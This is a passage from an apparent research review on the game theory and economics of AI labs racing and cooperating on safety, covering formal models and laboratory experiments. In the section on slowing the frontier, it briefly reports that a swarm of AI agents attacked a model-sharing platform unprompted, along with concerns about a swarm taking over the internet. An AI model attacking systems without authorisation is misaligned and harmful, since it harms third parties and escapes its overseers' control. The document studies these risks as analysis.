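The models differ mainly in how a partner's information affects the value of a firm's next dollar of security spending. In Gordon and colleagues' model, the information itself provides some security, so the next dollar adds less. In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, it makes further security cheaper. For example, if a rival reports that a certain firewall keeps failing, a firm can avoid wasting money on it. Security also attracts customers in their model, and people trust a firm more and buy more from it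 if they know that it learns from its rival's experience. Gal-Or and Ghose give this effect on demand as the main reason their result differs. If sharing put customers off instead, the firms in their model would share nothing.

Even when customers approve, the firms never share everything. Shared information might leak to the public and damage the firm that supplied it, and this risk eventually outweighs the benefits.

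In this model, closer competition leads firms to share more, provided that a firm doesn't lose too many customers when its rival invests in security. Sharing makes the rival's product more attractive, so the rival can charge more. The firm that shared can then raise its own price without losing as many customers. A price war would hurt firms more when their products are similar, so they gain more from avoiding one. Part of the firms' gain therefore comes from higher prices, but Gal-Or and Ghose find that customers and firms taken together are still better off with sharing.

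The result can reverse when the cost of security grows with sales. A firm that shares a cheaper method then lowers its rival's cost of serving each extra customer, which lets the rival cut its price. If this effect is large enough, a firm shares less when its rival shares more, which is closer to the free riding in Gordon and colleagues' model. AI safety includes both kinds of cost. A developer pays for a dangerous-capability test once per model, however many people use the model, while a filter that checks every conversation costs more as use grows. On this reasoning, developers would share tests more readily than cheaper filters.

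Gal-Or and Ghose also consider an industry body that sets investment and sharing to maximise its members' combined profits. It chooses more of both than the firms would separately, but less than would be best if customers' gains were also counted.

### How well the models fit AI safety

The first question for any joint safety project is how much research would spill over between the developers without it. In their 1990 erratum to *Cooperative and Noncooperative R & D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, D'Aspremont and Jacquemin suggest that general research spills over more than work on a specific application, and that the spillover also depends on how similar the products are and what the partners have agreed to share. They also correct a mistake in the original paper, showing that when the spillover is 0.4 or less, separate research comes closer to the socially best amount than either form of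 cooperation they modelled.

The spillover from a published safety method may be close to 1, but it is probably somewhat lower in practice, because rivals need skilled staff to use the method and it may not work as well on their models. Companies try to keep the details of an unfixed weakness secret because attackers could use them, and when they succeed the spillover is close to zero. Developers also have reason to keep test questions private, because a model that has trained on the answers can pass without being safe.

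How a joint programme adds value therefore depends on what the partners share. Publishable research would mostly have reached them anyway, like the 15 fixes that spread between A and B without any programme, so they gain mainly by paying together for research that none of them would have funded alone. With weaknesses and test questions, they can gain just by sharing what they already know, as long as they don't then look less hard themselves.

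Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that AI labs can avoid redundant work by exchanging safety methods and test measures. Gordon and colleagues' first example supports this, but it also shows that firms can save money without becoming safer. Safety improves only if the labs put some of the saved effort into finding or fixing other problems. Some repetition is also useful, because when two teams test the same AI model independently, one may notice what the other missed. None of these economic models includes that benefit.

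The models also assume that research benefits the firm that does it, through lower costs or higher sales. With a small spillover, joint budgets reduce research because each firm's research takes sales from the other. Safety work that customers never notice takes no sales from rivals, so firms don't have that reason to cut it, but they also have much less commercial reason to do it. Safety work can also affect how much a company sells. In the high-spillover example, joint budgets raise output by 19%. If each use of an AI system carries some risk to other people, cheaper safety work could lead to more use, which would cancel part of the reduction in risk.

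The biggest gap in these models is harm to outsiders. Gordon and colleagues count only the firms' own costs, and the other three models include only firms and their customers. If someone uses an AI model to attack a hospital's computers, the patients may be neither. Suppose a safety test costs $8 million, is worth $1 million to each of six developers, and would spare outsiders $20 million in harm. The test is well worth building, but the six developers won't build it even if they cooperate perfectly, because they would gain only $6 million between them. Cooperation leads each developer to consider its partners' gains but gives it no reason to consider the outsiders' $20 million.

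None of the four models includes an accident at one company that also harms its rivals. The risk of such an accident would give a company a reason to want its rivals to do safety research even if none of the results leaked. In the example with a spillover of 0.2, each extra dollar of cost cutting by one firm reduces the other's profit by about $18. If the research behind that dollar of cost cutting also spared the other firm more than about $18 in expected accident losses, setting budgets jointly would raise research instead of lowering it.

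## Game models of labs that share a risk of catastrophe

People most fear a frontier AI accident that would ruin the developer's rivals too. Game theorists model the situation as a race that every lab wants to win, but in which a catastrophe at any lab can destroy them all. The main models don't include joint safety research, but they do show what happens to a race when safety improves or when labs learn more about each other, and joint work can lead to both.

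### Knowing where a rival stands

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first AI. Each team wants to win because it expects the first AI to be very powerful, and it can speed up by skimping on safety. Adding teams or increasing the enmity between them can raise the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, the danger in the model also grows as the teams learn more about each other's capabilities.

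A simplified race between two teams shows how this can happen. Each team is randomly assigned a skill level between 0 and 1, and picks a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI causes no disaster. The team with the higher value of skill minus safety wins, and a team gets nothing unless it wins and avoids disaster.

If neither team knows its own skill or the other's, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. A team that chose a lower level would win more often, but the extra wins would not make up for the extra disasters.

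If both teams know each other's skill as well as their own, the team that is behind gives up all its safety to catch up, because it gets nothing unless it wins. The leader stays in front only if its safety level is smaller than its lead. With a lead of 0.1, it has to accept a 90% chance of disaster. The average lead is one third, so the average chance of disaster rises to about 67%.

Mutual model testing could have the same drawback, because a company that tests a rival's model also learns how capable that model is. But the teams in the game choose their safety levels only once. Real companies can respond when they see a rival speed up, and that possibility may discourage the rival from speeding up.

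### The call to slow down

Two newer game models address a question that Anthropic's chief executive raised in the autumn of 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. AI systems had begun to help build their successors, which could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to control it. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

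The Anthropic co-founder wanted outside evaluators embedded in every frontier company. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, and governments to seek a global agreement. Because laws take time, he thought companies should start setting standards together voluntarily, The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

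Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how powerful AI might go wrong. He argued that an extra year or two of work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) could now greatly reduce the risk. If the companies coordinated, none would have to sacrifice its commercial advantage. Anthropic was winning the race at the time, as Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, so a limit that slowed every lab equally would have kept it in the lead.

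### What a month of delay is worth

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) asks how much faster labs develop AI when they race than when a common rule binds them all. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

Each lab divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and serving customers. Safety research always gets 5%. The lab chooses only the share that goes to capability research, and that share stays fixed for the whole period. With a larger share, the lab reaches the end sooner.

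The hazard is the rate per month at which a catastrophe occurs. A catastrophe at any lab ends every lab's business. The hazard is higher when models are more capable or are improving quickly, and it falls as safety knowledge builds up. The cumulative hazard H is the hazard added up over the whole period. The probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so an H of 1.39 means a probability of 75%.

A lab that slows down spends more months exposed to danger, but it reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge. The value of a month, V, is how much H falls, on net, if all the labs take one month longer. If the labs learned nothing from safety research, V would be negative in Gan's calibration, and even a common rule would not slow them down.

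The condition for accepting another month of delay uses four more symbols:

- N is the number of labs.
- r is the monthly discount rate, the fraction of its value that a payoff loses by arriving a month later.
- κ measures how much speed matters for winning a commercial prize, which goes to one lab. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by e^κ.
- π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. If the prize is worth Π and each lab's business is worth B besides, π = Π/(Π + NB).

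Under a common rule, the labs pick one research share for all of them, so as to maximise their combined payoff. One of them will win the prize however long they take, so another month costs them only r. They accept it if

V ≥ r

A racing lab decides for itself. It controls only one of N sources of danger, so its own delay removes only V/N of the hazard. The delay costs it r, plus some of its chance of winning the prize, which is worth κ(N − 1)π/N of its expected payoff. Multiplying both sides by N gives the condition for a racing lab:

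V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan sets N at 3, r at 0.25%, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5. If one of three level labs falls a month behind, its chance of winning drops from 33.3% to about 31.7%. That costs it 2.5% of its expected payoff, and discounting costs another 0.25%. The lab's own delay would have to remove 2.75% of hazard to make up for this, and it removes only a third of V, so V must be at least 8.3% a month. Under a common rule, 0.25% is enough. (A V of 8.3% means that a month's delay lowers H by 0.083.)

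The difference has a large effect on how fast the labs go:

| | Computing power for capability research | Length of the takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, with a prize that does not depend on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that delays the end by 12 months at most | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

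A share of 0.06% almost stops capability research at first. The labs still reach the end because their computing power doubles every six months, growing nearly 3,000-fold over 69 months. The 12-month limit is closer to Amodei's "extra year or two" and still lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 47%.

The labs in the model race hard because they want the prize and because each ignores the danger its speed creates for the others. If the prize no longer depends on speed, the probability of catastrophe falls to 12%. If the labs still compete for the prize but each takes into account all the danger its research adds, including the danger to the others, the probability falls to 33%.

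Gan finds that labs would also slow to the pace of a common rule if each published its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each would face the full hazard its research added. This result does not apply to publishing safety findings, because that leaves every lab's capability lead in place. The model leaves out the help that publishing capability findings would give foreign rivals.

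### One lab's restraint

If one lab cuts its capability research to 0.06% on its own, the other two slow a little, from 50% to 35%, because each has slightly less to gain from a head start when one competitor is almost out of the contest. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction that a common rule achieves. A milder limit adopted by one lab achieves a similar share of the reduction from a common limit. If one lab cuts its share to 10%, the probability falls to 68%, whereas the same limit on all three would lower it to 52%.

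Rivals may even speed up when one lab slows down slightly. In Gan's model, labs that start out level respond to a rival's small cut in speed by slowing down only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times each lab's other business, where N is the number of labs. That threshold is three times for three labs and eight times for four. Gan sets the prize at exactly three times, so with three labs, a very small cut by one leaves the others' speed unchanged.

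Anthropic has since delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones, according to Gangwar (2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). Six weeks is far less than the restraint in Gan's examples, so in this game model the delay would do little to slow the industry.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes another way for one company to influence the rest. He tells new recruits to inform the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices made them choose it, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Gan's model doesn't include competition for staff, so it can't capture this effect. But Amodei offers only his own experience as evidence, and a rival can copy a popular safety practice far more easily than it can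 delay a model.

Amodei also asks for laws that would bind his competitors. He suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before companies use powerful new models to build more advanced ones, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. This waiting period would be a common rule, though much looser than the one in Gan's model.

### More labs in the race

With two racing labs instead of three, the probability of catastrophe in Gan's model is 53%. With four it is 81%, because the labs put everything they can into capability research. These figures assume that the total hazard at a given speed is the same however many labs there are. If each new lab adds its own hazard, the labs may put a smaller share of their effort into capability research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in all of Gan's examples, which go up to five labs.

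In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Devoting more to speed makes a firm more likely to be first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), but leaves less for safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they devote more to speed and less to safety, and the risk of disaster rises. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though achieving AGI would, on average, leave them worse off.

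In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on risk reverses at the critical number of firms. This may matter for joint safety work, which could free up staff and computing power if labs stop repeating each other's tests. If these savings act like extra resources, AGI will arrive sooner, and whether risk rises or falls will depend on the number of labs racing. A joint programme does not change that number, since the partners share safety results but still compete to be first.

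### When better safety leads to more speed

Gan examines offsetting, where better safety leads labs to develop faster, by supposing that the same computing power adds 25% more safety knowledge each month. If the labs kept capability research at 50%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But they raise it to 61%, so the probability falls only to 66%, and about a quarter of the gain is lost.

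Better safety research changes V, the value of waiting, in two ways. Each month of delay removes a larger fraction of the danger ahead, but there is less danger left to remove. When labs do 50% capability research, these effects nearly cancel out, and V falls slightly, to below the 8.3% that makes a racing lab willing to wait. Each lab then gains by going faster. V rises again as the labs speed up, and returns to 8.3% when they reach 61% capability research.

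The size of the offset, and even its direction, depends on how productive safety research was to begin with:

| Productivity of safety research (1 = main case) | Probability of catastrophe if labs kept research at 50% | Research share that racing labs choose | Probability of catastrophe at that share | Probability under a common rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 | 86% | 95% | 89% | 7.4% |
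| 1 | 75% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 1.25 | 63% | 61% | 66% | 4.9% |
| 1.5 | 51% | 78% | 59% | 4.3% |
| 2 | 32% | 95% | 44% | 3.5% |

When safety research is more productive than in the main case, faster development cancels between 26% and 34% of the gain. But when productivity rises from 0.75 to 1, racing labs slow down, from 95% to 50%. The probability of catastrophe then falls by 14 percentage points, compared with 11 if they had stayed at 50%. Labs go as fast as they can when safety research is very unproductive, because waiting achieves so little, and improving the research gives them a reason to wait.

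Putting more computing power into safety research has a similar effect. If every lab raises the share from 5% to 25%, safety knowledge grows about 1.6 times as fast. The labs respond by putting all their remaining computing power into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 54%. The White House Accord calls for safety checks but doesn't limit speed, so in the model each lab still has as much to gain from speeding up.

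Gan does not model labs that share safety research, so treating the 25% improvement as the effect of a joint programme is an interpretation. This interpretation assumes that the programme makes safety research 25% more productive at every lab, takes nothing away from other work, and leaves safety budgets unchanged. The programme's added value would then be 9 percentage points, the difference between a 75% and a 66% probability of catastrophe. An evaluator who assumed that the labs' speed stayed the same would report an added value of 12 percentage points.

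Under a common rule, the same improvement would only lower the probability from 5.8% to 4.9%. The joint programme would add about a tenth as much, because the slower pace would already remove most of the danger.

### Staying behind a safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose how fast their capability grows, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and can change that speed at any time. A safety threshold also rises, at a steady speed g between 0 and 1. The threshold represents how far alignment research has come or how well institutions have prepared.

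There is no risk while both firms are at or below the threshold. If either goes above it, both face a risk of disaster that can grow with the distance above the threshold, and a disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Before a disaster, each extra unit of capability raises a firm's profit by α, and each unit its rival gains lowers it by β. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance equally.

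Two firms that start level with the threshold can pace, which means rising with it at speed g and taking no risk. They can also race and pull further above it. The outcome depends on the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold worth exactly as much as it is under the actual, changing hazard. The right-hand column uses α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5:

| Effective hazard | Behaviour that can last | Range in the example |
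| --- | --- | --- |
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only | Below 0.5 |
| From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α | Racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only | Above 1 |

Firms that race gain capability faster than firms that slow down, by 1 − g. When both race, each unit of capability is worth only α − β to a firm, because its rival gains one too. Racing is still worthwhile if the hazard is smaller than this benefit. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up more, because it loses the full α on each unit it forgoes. If the rival never slows down, a firm benefits from slowing down, at least briefly, only when the hazard exceeds (1 − g)α.

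When the hazard is between these limits, each firm's choice depends on what it expects from the other. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the effective hazard is 0.9, and two firms that are level would each earn about 16% more by pacing together than by racing. But if a firm with a small lead slows down while its rival keeps racing, it earns 1.5% less than if it had raced. A joint standard might help by giving each firm a reason to expect the other to hold back. When the hazard is below both limits, an unenforced standard would not be enough, because each firm would gain by breaking it.

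A firm also races if it starts far above the threshold, even when the hazard is high enough for pacing to last from other starting points, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up.

### Secret progress

AI companies often use new models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it. Until deployment, rivals can't see the capability, and it brings neither profit nor risk. A firm that secretly races can therefore build a lead of (1 − g)L that its rival can no longer prevent.

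Pacing fails whatever the lag if the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), and can last whatever the lag if the hazard is at least (1 − g)α. Between these limits, it lasts only if the lag is short enough, provided that the hazard never rises as high as (1 − g)α. With the example's numbers, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold, pacing can last if the secret lead is no more than about 0.3 units of capability, which would raise a firm's profit by roughly 80%. A longer lag would make cheating worthwhile.

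Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag before firms learn of a rival's progress, by revealing it before release. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong and his colleagues, however, knowing more about rivals makes the race more dangerous. Each team in that model chooses only once, so it can use the information only to work out how much safety it must give up to win. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model choose repeatedly, so a firm has less reason to speed up if it knows its rival will notice and do the same. Testing a rival's models regularly may therefore support restraint better than a single test that reveals who is ahead.

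### Why the models disagree about better safety

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress favours pacing. Suppose the rate of safety progress, g, rises by 25%, from 0.5 to 0.625, while the hazard above the threshold stays at 0.9. The hazard above which only pacing lasts then falls from 1 to 0.75. Racing can no longer last, because the hazard of 0.9 is now above that level. In Gan's model, by contrast, making safety research 25% more productive leads labs to race harder.

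The main reason is that Fudenberg and Koh's model, unlike Gan's, includes a safe speed. In Gan's model, safety knowledge reduces the danger at every speed but never removes it, so an improvement leaves labs less danger to avoid by waiting. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an improvement raises the safe speed, so firms give up less by pacing, while racing is still dangerous.

Firms that pace also develop faster when safety improves, at 0.625 instead of 0.5 in the example. But they stay at the threshold, so the extra speed adds no risk. If labs sped up after a joint safety programme, an evaluator would therefore need to know whether their safety methods could still handle the new speed.

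The effect of joint research may depend on which game model describes it better. A method that makes every AI model somewhat less likely to cheat, with no clear point at which cheating stops being dangerous, fits Gan's model more closely. A test that shows whether developers can safely train the next AI model is more like Fudenberg and Koh's threshold. Such a test would favour restraint only if going beyond what it shows to be safe were dangerous enough for the labs themselves.

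### How much weight the numbers can bear

Gan takes the 75% probability of catastrophe and the 18-month takeoff from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also takes the 50% research share as given and sets κ to the value that makes racing labs choose it, so the model does not independently predict how hard they race.

If the probability of catastrophe is 25% instead of 75%, a racing lab accepts another month if V is at least 1.7%. A common rule then lowers the probability to about 4%, which removes 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%, but these don't assume a takeoff at full speed, so Gan's figure should be higher. If it were below about 12%, the labs would go past 50% research even without a prize for speed, and no value of κ could make the model fit.

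The model has a similar problem if the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, which is within the range of the AI Futures Project's own median forecasts. With κ kept at 0.075, labs facing a takeoff of 9 or 12 months put 95% of their computing power into capability research.

The assumption that safety research always gets 5% affects joint work more directly. It rules out free riding, because no lab can cut its own safety research when a partner's results arrive. Gan could not simply drop this assumption, because serving customers earns nothing in the model. Labs that were free to choose would move all the computing power used to serve customers into safety.

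Fudenberg and Koh take safety progress as given, so their threshold rises at the same speed whatever the firms do. Both firms also always know where it is. Real developers can't be sure how capable an AI system can become before it is dangerous, and two labs that both want to pace may disagree about where to stop. Joint testing could help them agree, but we can't use Fudenberg and Koh's model to estimate that benefit because its firms never disagree.

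Both models also leave out the harm a catastrophe would do to everyone else. Gan's common rule maximizes the labs' combined payoff, which may not be best for the public. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would find it easier to pace if they took any of society's losses into account.

A model that estimates the added value of joint safety research would need to let labs choose how much safety work to do and how much of it to share. If Fudenberg and Koh's threshold rose faster when the firms spent more on safety, each firm would be tempted to free ride on the other. A programme that got both firms to contribute could then add value, but one that only shared results might lead each firm to cut its own research, as firms cut security spending in Gordon and colleagues' model.

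## Laboratory experiments on safety choices and cooperation between rivals

Game models assume that every developer works out and makes its best move. To see what people actually do, researchers pay them to play simplified versions of these situations. Researchers can also run the same game with and without a chance to cooperate, which nobody can do with the AI industry. The main experiment on an AI race has no such comparison, so the best laboratory evidence on cooperation comes from games about climate change.

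### An AI race between pairs of people

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online and matched them in pairs. Each player ran a company racing the other's to develop a technology. Earlier studies, such as *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020), had examined similar races using only simulated players.

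In every round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved their company forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's choices and positions. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

Players earned points worth £2 per 100. In each round, they got 1 point each if both chose safe and 2 points each if both chose unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player got 2.4 points and the safe player got 0.6. These amounts were small compared with the 100-point prize for the player who was ahead at the end. If the players tied, they split the prize.

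The winner could suffer a setback and lose everything she had earned in the race, and players who tied each faced the same risk. The chance of a setback was the treatment's maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% chance of losing everything.

Of the 471 people recruited, 340 finished. The main analysis covers 338 people from 172 pairs and counts their choices from the second round onwards. The last two columns of the table show each player's expected earnings in a race of average length.

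| Maximum risk | Players | Unsafe choices | Expected points if both always choose safe | Expected points if both always choose unsafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 59 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 59 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 59 | 6.8 |

Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would choose safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They found no difference. At 90%, two players who always chose unsafe could expect to earn about a ninth of what two safe players would, yet people still chose unsafe more than half the time. Players' general appetite for risk, which the researchers measured with a gambling task before the race, did not predict their choices either.

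People did choose the unsafe option more often when the maximum risk was only 10%, but that comparison is weaker. The researchers added this treatment later, and 69% of its players were South African, compared with 23% and 43% in the other two treatments. The difference was no longer statistically significant after they accounted for players' backgrounds and the influence of paired players on each other.

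### Responding to a rival

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the data. The clearest was that players responded to their rival's last choice. Among players who had chosen safe in the previous round, the odds of choosing unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had chosen unsafe. A player who would otherwise choose unsafe half the time would then choose it about 65% of the time.

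The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about 34%, which would turn a 50% chance into 57%. This result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). The estimate was reversed after a player's own unsafe choice, when players who were further ahead were more likely to choose unsafe again.

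The researchers acknowledge that these patterns may not show cause and effect, because they did not control what the rival did or who was behind. Some pairs may have got into the habit of playing unsafely. When a second analysis accounted for each pair's general level of unsafe play, the odds of an unsafe choice were only about 1.3 times as high after a rival's unsafe choice as after a safe one, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance. A stronger test would have a computer play the rival and choose its moves at random.

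If people do copy their rivals, an agreement that prevents one unsafe choice may also prevent some of the unsafe choices that would have followed it. But Fernández Domingos and Han did not test any agreement. Players could not talk to each other or make promises, and all three treatments had the same rules for competing. The rates of 56% to 64% are therefore a baseline without cooperation, and we can't infer from them how much cooperation would add. We also can't infer how much competition contributed to the unsafe play, because nobody played without a rival.

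The payoffs do give a rough idea of what was at stake. If an agreement moved two players from always choosing unsafe to always choosing safe, each would gain about 32 points when the maximum risk was 60% and about 52 when it was 90%. When the maximum was 10%, each would lose about 2 points.

The risk in this game also falls only on the player who takes it. A rival's unsafe choices can make a player lose the prize but can't cause her an accident. A player who comes second faces no risk, however recklessly she has played. Unlike the labs in Gan's model and in Fudenberg and Koh's, the players faced no risk of a shared catastrophe, so they might have valued a safety agreement less than AI companies would.

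### The same race with language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had AI language models play the same game against copies of themselves. They compared seven models with the human players over the first five rounds of each race. The humans chose the unsafe option 56% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano came closest to them at 54%. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%. Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

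The models differed greatly from one another, but most played much the same way from one race to the next. Pham and colleagues used software to sort the records of play into 11 common patterns. People used all 11, whereas three patterns covered 95% of GPT-5-nano's play and two covered all of Claude Opus 5's. Even GPT-5.4-nano did not play like a typical person, since about half of its records fitted none of the patterns.

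These results are weak evidence about AI companies. Sixty records from one model are more like one player answering the same question sixty times than sixty players answering it once. The models' choices also depended heavily on their instructions, so a researcher could produce a reckless or a careful industry by rewriting a sentence. When the researchers changed the description of a company's executive from very cautious to very bold, the share of unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

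It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this most thoroughly on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly, but only 22% of questions about how a round would change the state of the race. The seven models may have done better. However well they understood the game, it did not include agreements or shared accidents.

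### Groups that share a risk

Climate experiments include the shared danger that the AI race lacks. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) tested whether a group would reach a common target if everyone stood to lose by missing it. They put people in groups of six and gave each person €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept the money they had left. If it fell short, they lost that money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the treatment.

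Most groups missed the target. Even when the risk was 90%, only about half of the groups reached it, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which later used the same game.

However, reaching the target did not always leave players better off on average. A group could reach it if each player gave €2 every round and kept €20. If nobody gave anything, each player could expect to keep €4 with a 90% risk, €20 with a 50% risk and €36 with a 10% risk. Compared with giving nothing, cooperating to reach the target would therefore gain each player an average of €16 at the 90% risk, make no difference at 50% and lose them €16 at 10%. Counting the groups that reached the target would measure how much they cooperated, but not whether they benefited.

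*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that groups did better in this kind of game when players could tell one another how they felt and what they expected, even if they came from different cultures. Communication helped people who were already willing to contribute keep going when their group had fallen behind, but it made no difference to committed free riders.

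If companies behaved the same way, a joint safety programme would do more to keep careful developers careful than to win over a developer determined to free ride. It would still add value wherever careful developers would otherwise have given up on safety.

### Pledges when nobody knows where the danger begins

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, examined what happens to promises when people don't know how much effort will be enough. They randomly assigned 400 German students to four treatments, each with ten groups of ten. The instructions did not mention climate change.

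Each student could buy up to 20 chips for the group, the first ten at €0.10 each and the rest at €1 each. Every chip returned €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every member suffered a large loss. Before buying, each student proposed a total for the group and made a non-binding pledge of how many chips they would buy, and everyone saw these figures. After five practice rounds with other people, each group played once for real money.

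In the first treatment, students knew that the threshold was 150 chips and the loss was €15. In the others, they knew only a range for the loss (€10 to €20), the threshold (100 to 200 chips), or both. A computerised spinning wheel then picked each exact figure.

| What the students did not know | Groups that avoided the loss | Average chips pledged by a group | Average chips bought by a group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
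| Nothing | 8 of 10 | 147 | 151 |
| The size of the loss | 10 of 10 | 144 | 156 |
| The threshold | 0 of 10 | 158 | 77 |
| Both | 0 of 10 | 155 | 80 |

When students knew the threshold, 98% of them bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. Only two groups failed, each because one person bought far fewer. When the threshold was uncertain, groups pledged slightly more but bought only about half as much, and between 75% and 82% of students broke their pledges.

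The payoffs help to explain the difference. If the threshold is 150 and every student in a group keeps a pledge to buy 15 chips, each spends €6 and ends up with €32.50, including a €20 fund that students could not spend on chips. A student who buys nothing while the other nine keep their pledges saves €6 but triggers the €15 loss and ends up with €22.75, so nobody gains by breaking a pledge as long as the others keep theirs.

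If the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200, each chip beyond the hundredth lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to each student, and the chip also returns €0.05 to each, so the buyer gains €0.20 from a chip that costs €1, while the whole group gains €2. The group would do best if everyone bought these chips, but each student does better by letting others buy them.

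Every treatment included pledges, so the experiment does not measure how much they added. The pledges may not explain why eight out of ten groups succeeded, compared with roughly half of Milinski and colleagues' groups, because the two games also differed in group size, number of rounds and payoffs. Barrett and Dannenberg's review of earlier experiments suggests that communication works well when people only need to coordinate, and less reliably when each person gains by breaking an agreement. It works best face to face in small groups, and also helps when combined with punishment.

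Later work supports the main result. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that coordination has collapsed in other experiments with uncertain thresholds, though people still cooperate more than they do with no threshold. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that cooperation would succeed when uncertainty was below a certain level and fail when it was higher. Their experiment strongly supported the prediction.

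The 2012 payoffs show how abrupt this change can be. If researchers narrowed the threshold's possible range from 100 chips to 50, an expensive chip, which costs €1, would be worth only €0.35 to its buyer. Buying it would pay off only if the range were narrower than about 16 chips.

These experiments suggest that Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that both firms know where the safety threshold is matters a great deal. A programme of joint tests might greatly reduce uncertainty about the threshold but still not visibly change AI companies' behaviour, because too much uncertainty remained. An evaluator who looked only at behaviour would then conclude that the programme had achieved nothing, even if it had brought the companies most of the way to a workable agreement.

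Companies may have less need to agree on how bad a disaster would be. In the experiment, uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm, though even the smallest possible loss was large enough to be worth avoiding.

### How far the results apply to companies

Barrett and Dannenberg assigned students to treatments at random, so they can be confident that uncertainty about the threshold caused cooperation to collapse. Groups avoided the loss in 18 of 20 games when they knew the threshold and in none of 20 when they didn't. This establishes causation within a game where ten equal players each make one decision and can count the chips afterwards.

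A company's decisions involve many more people than a student's, including lawyers who may forbid the kind of conversation that helped players in the laboratory and investors who may object if the company keeps a costly promise. But AI companies deal with one another for years, so rivals may stop sharing information with a company that breaks its pledge, whereas a student who broke hers never played with the same group again. Companies can also hide how much they spend on safety, which the students could not do. Since some of these differences make promises easier to break and others discourage breaking them, companies might keep their promises either more often or less often than the students did.

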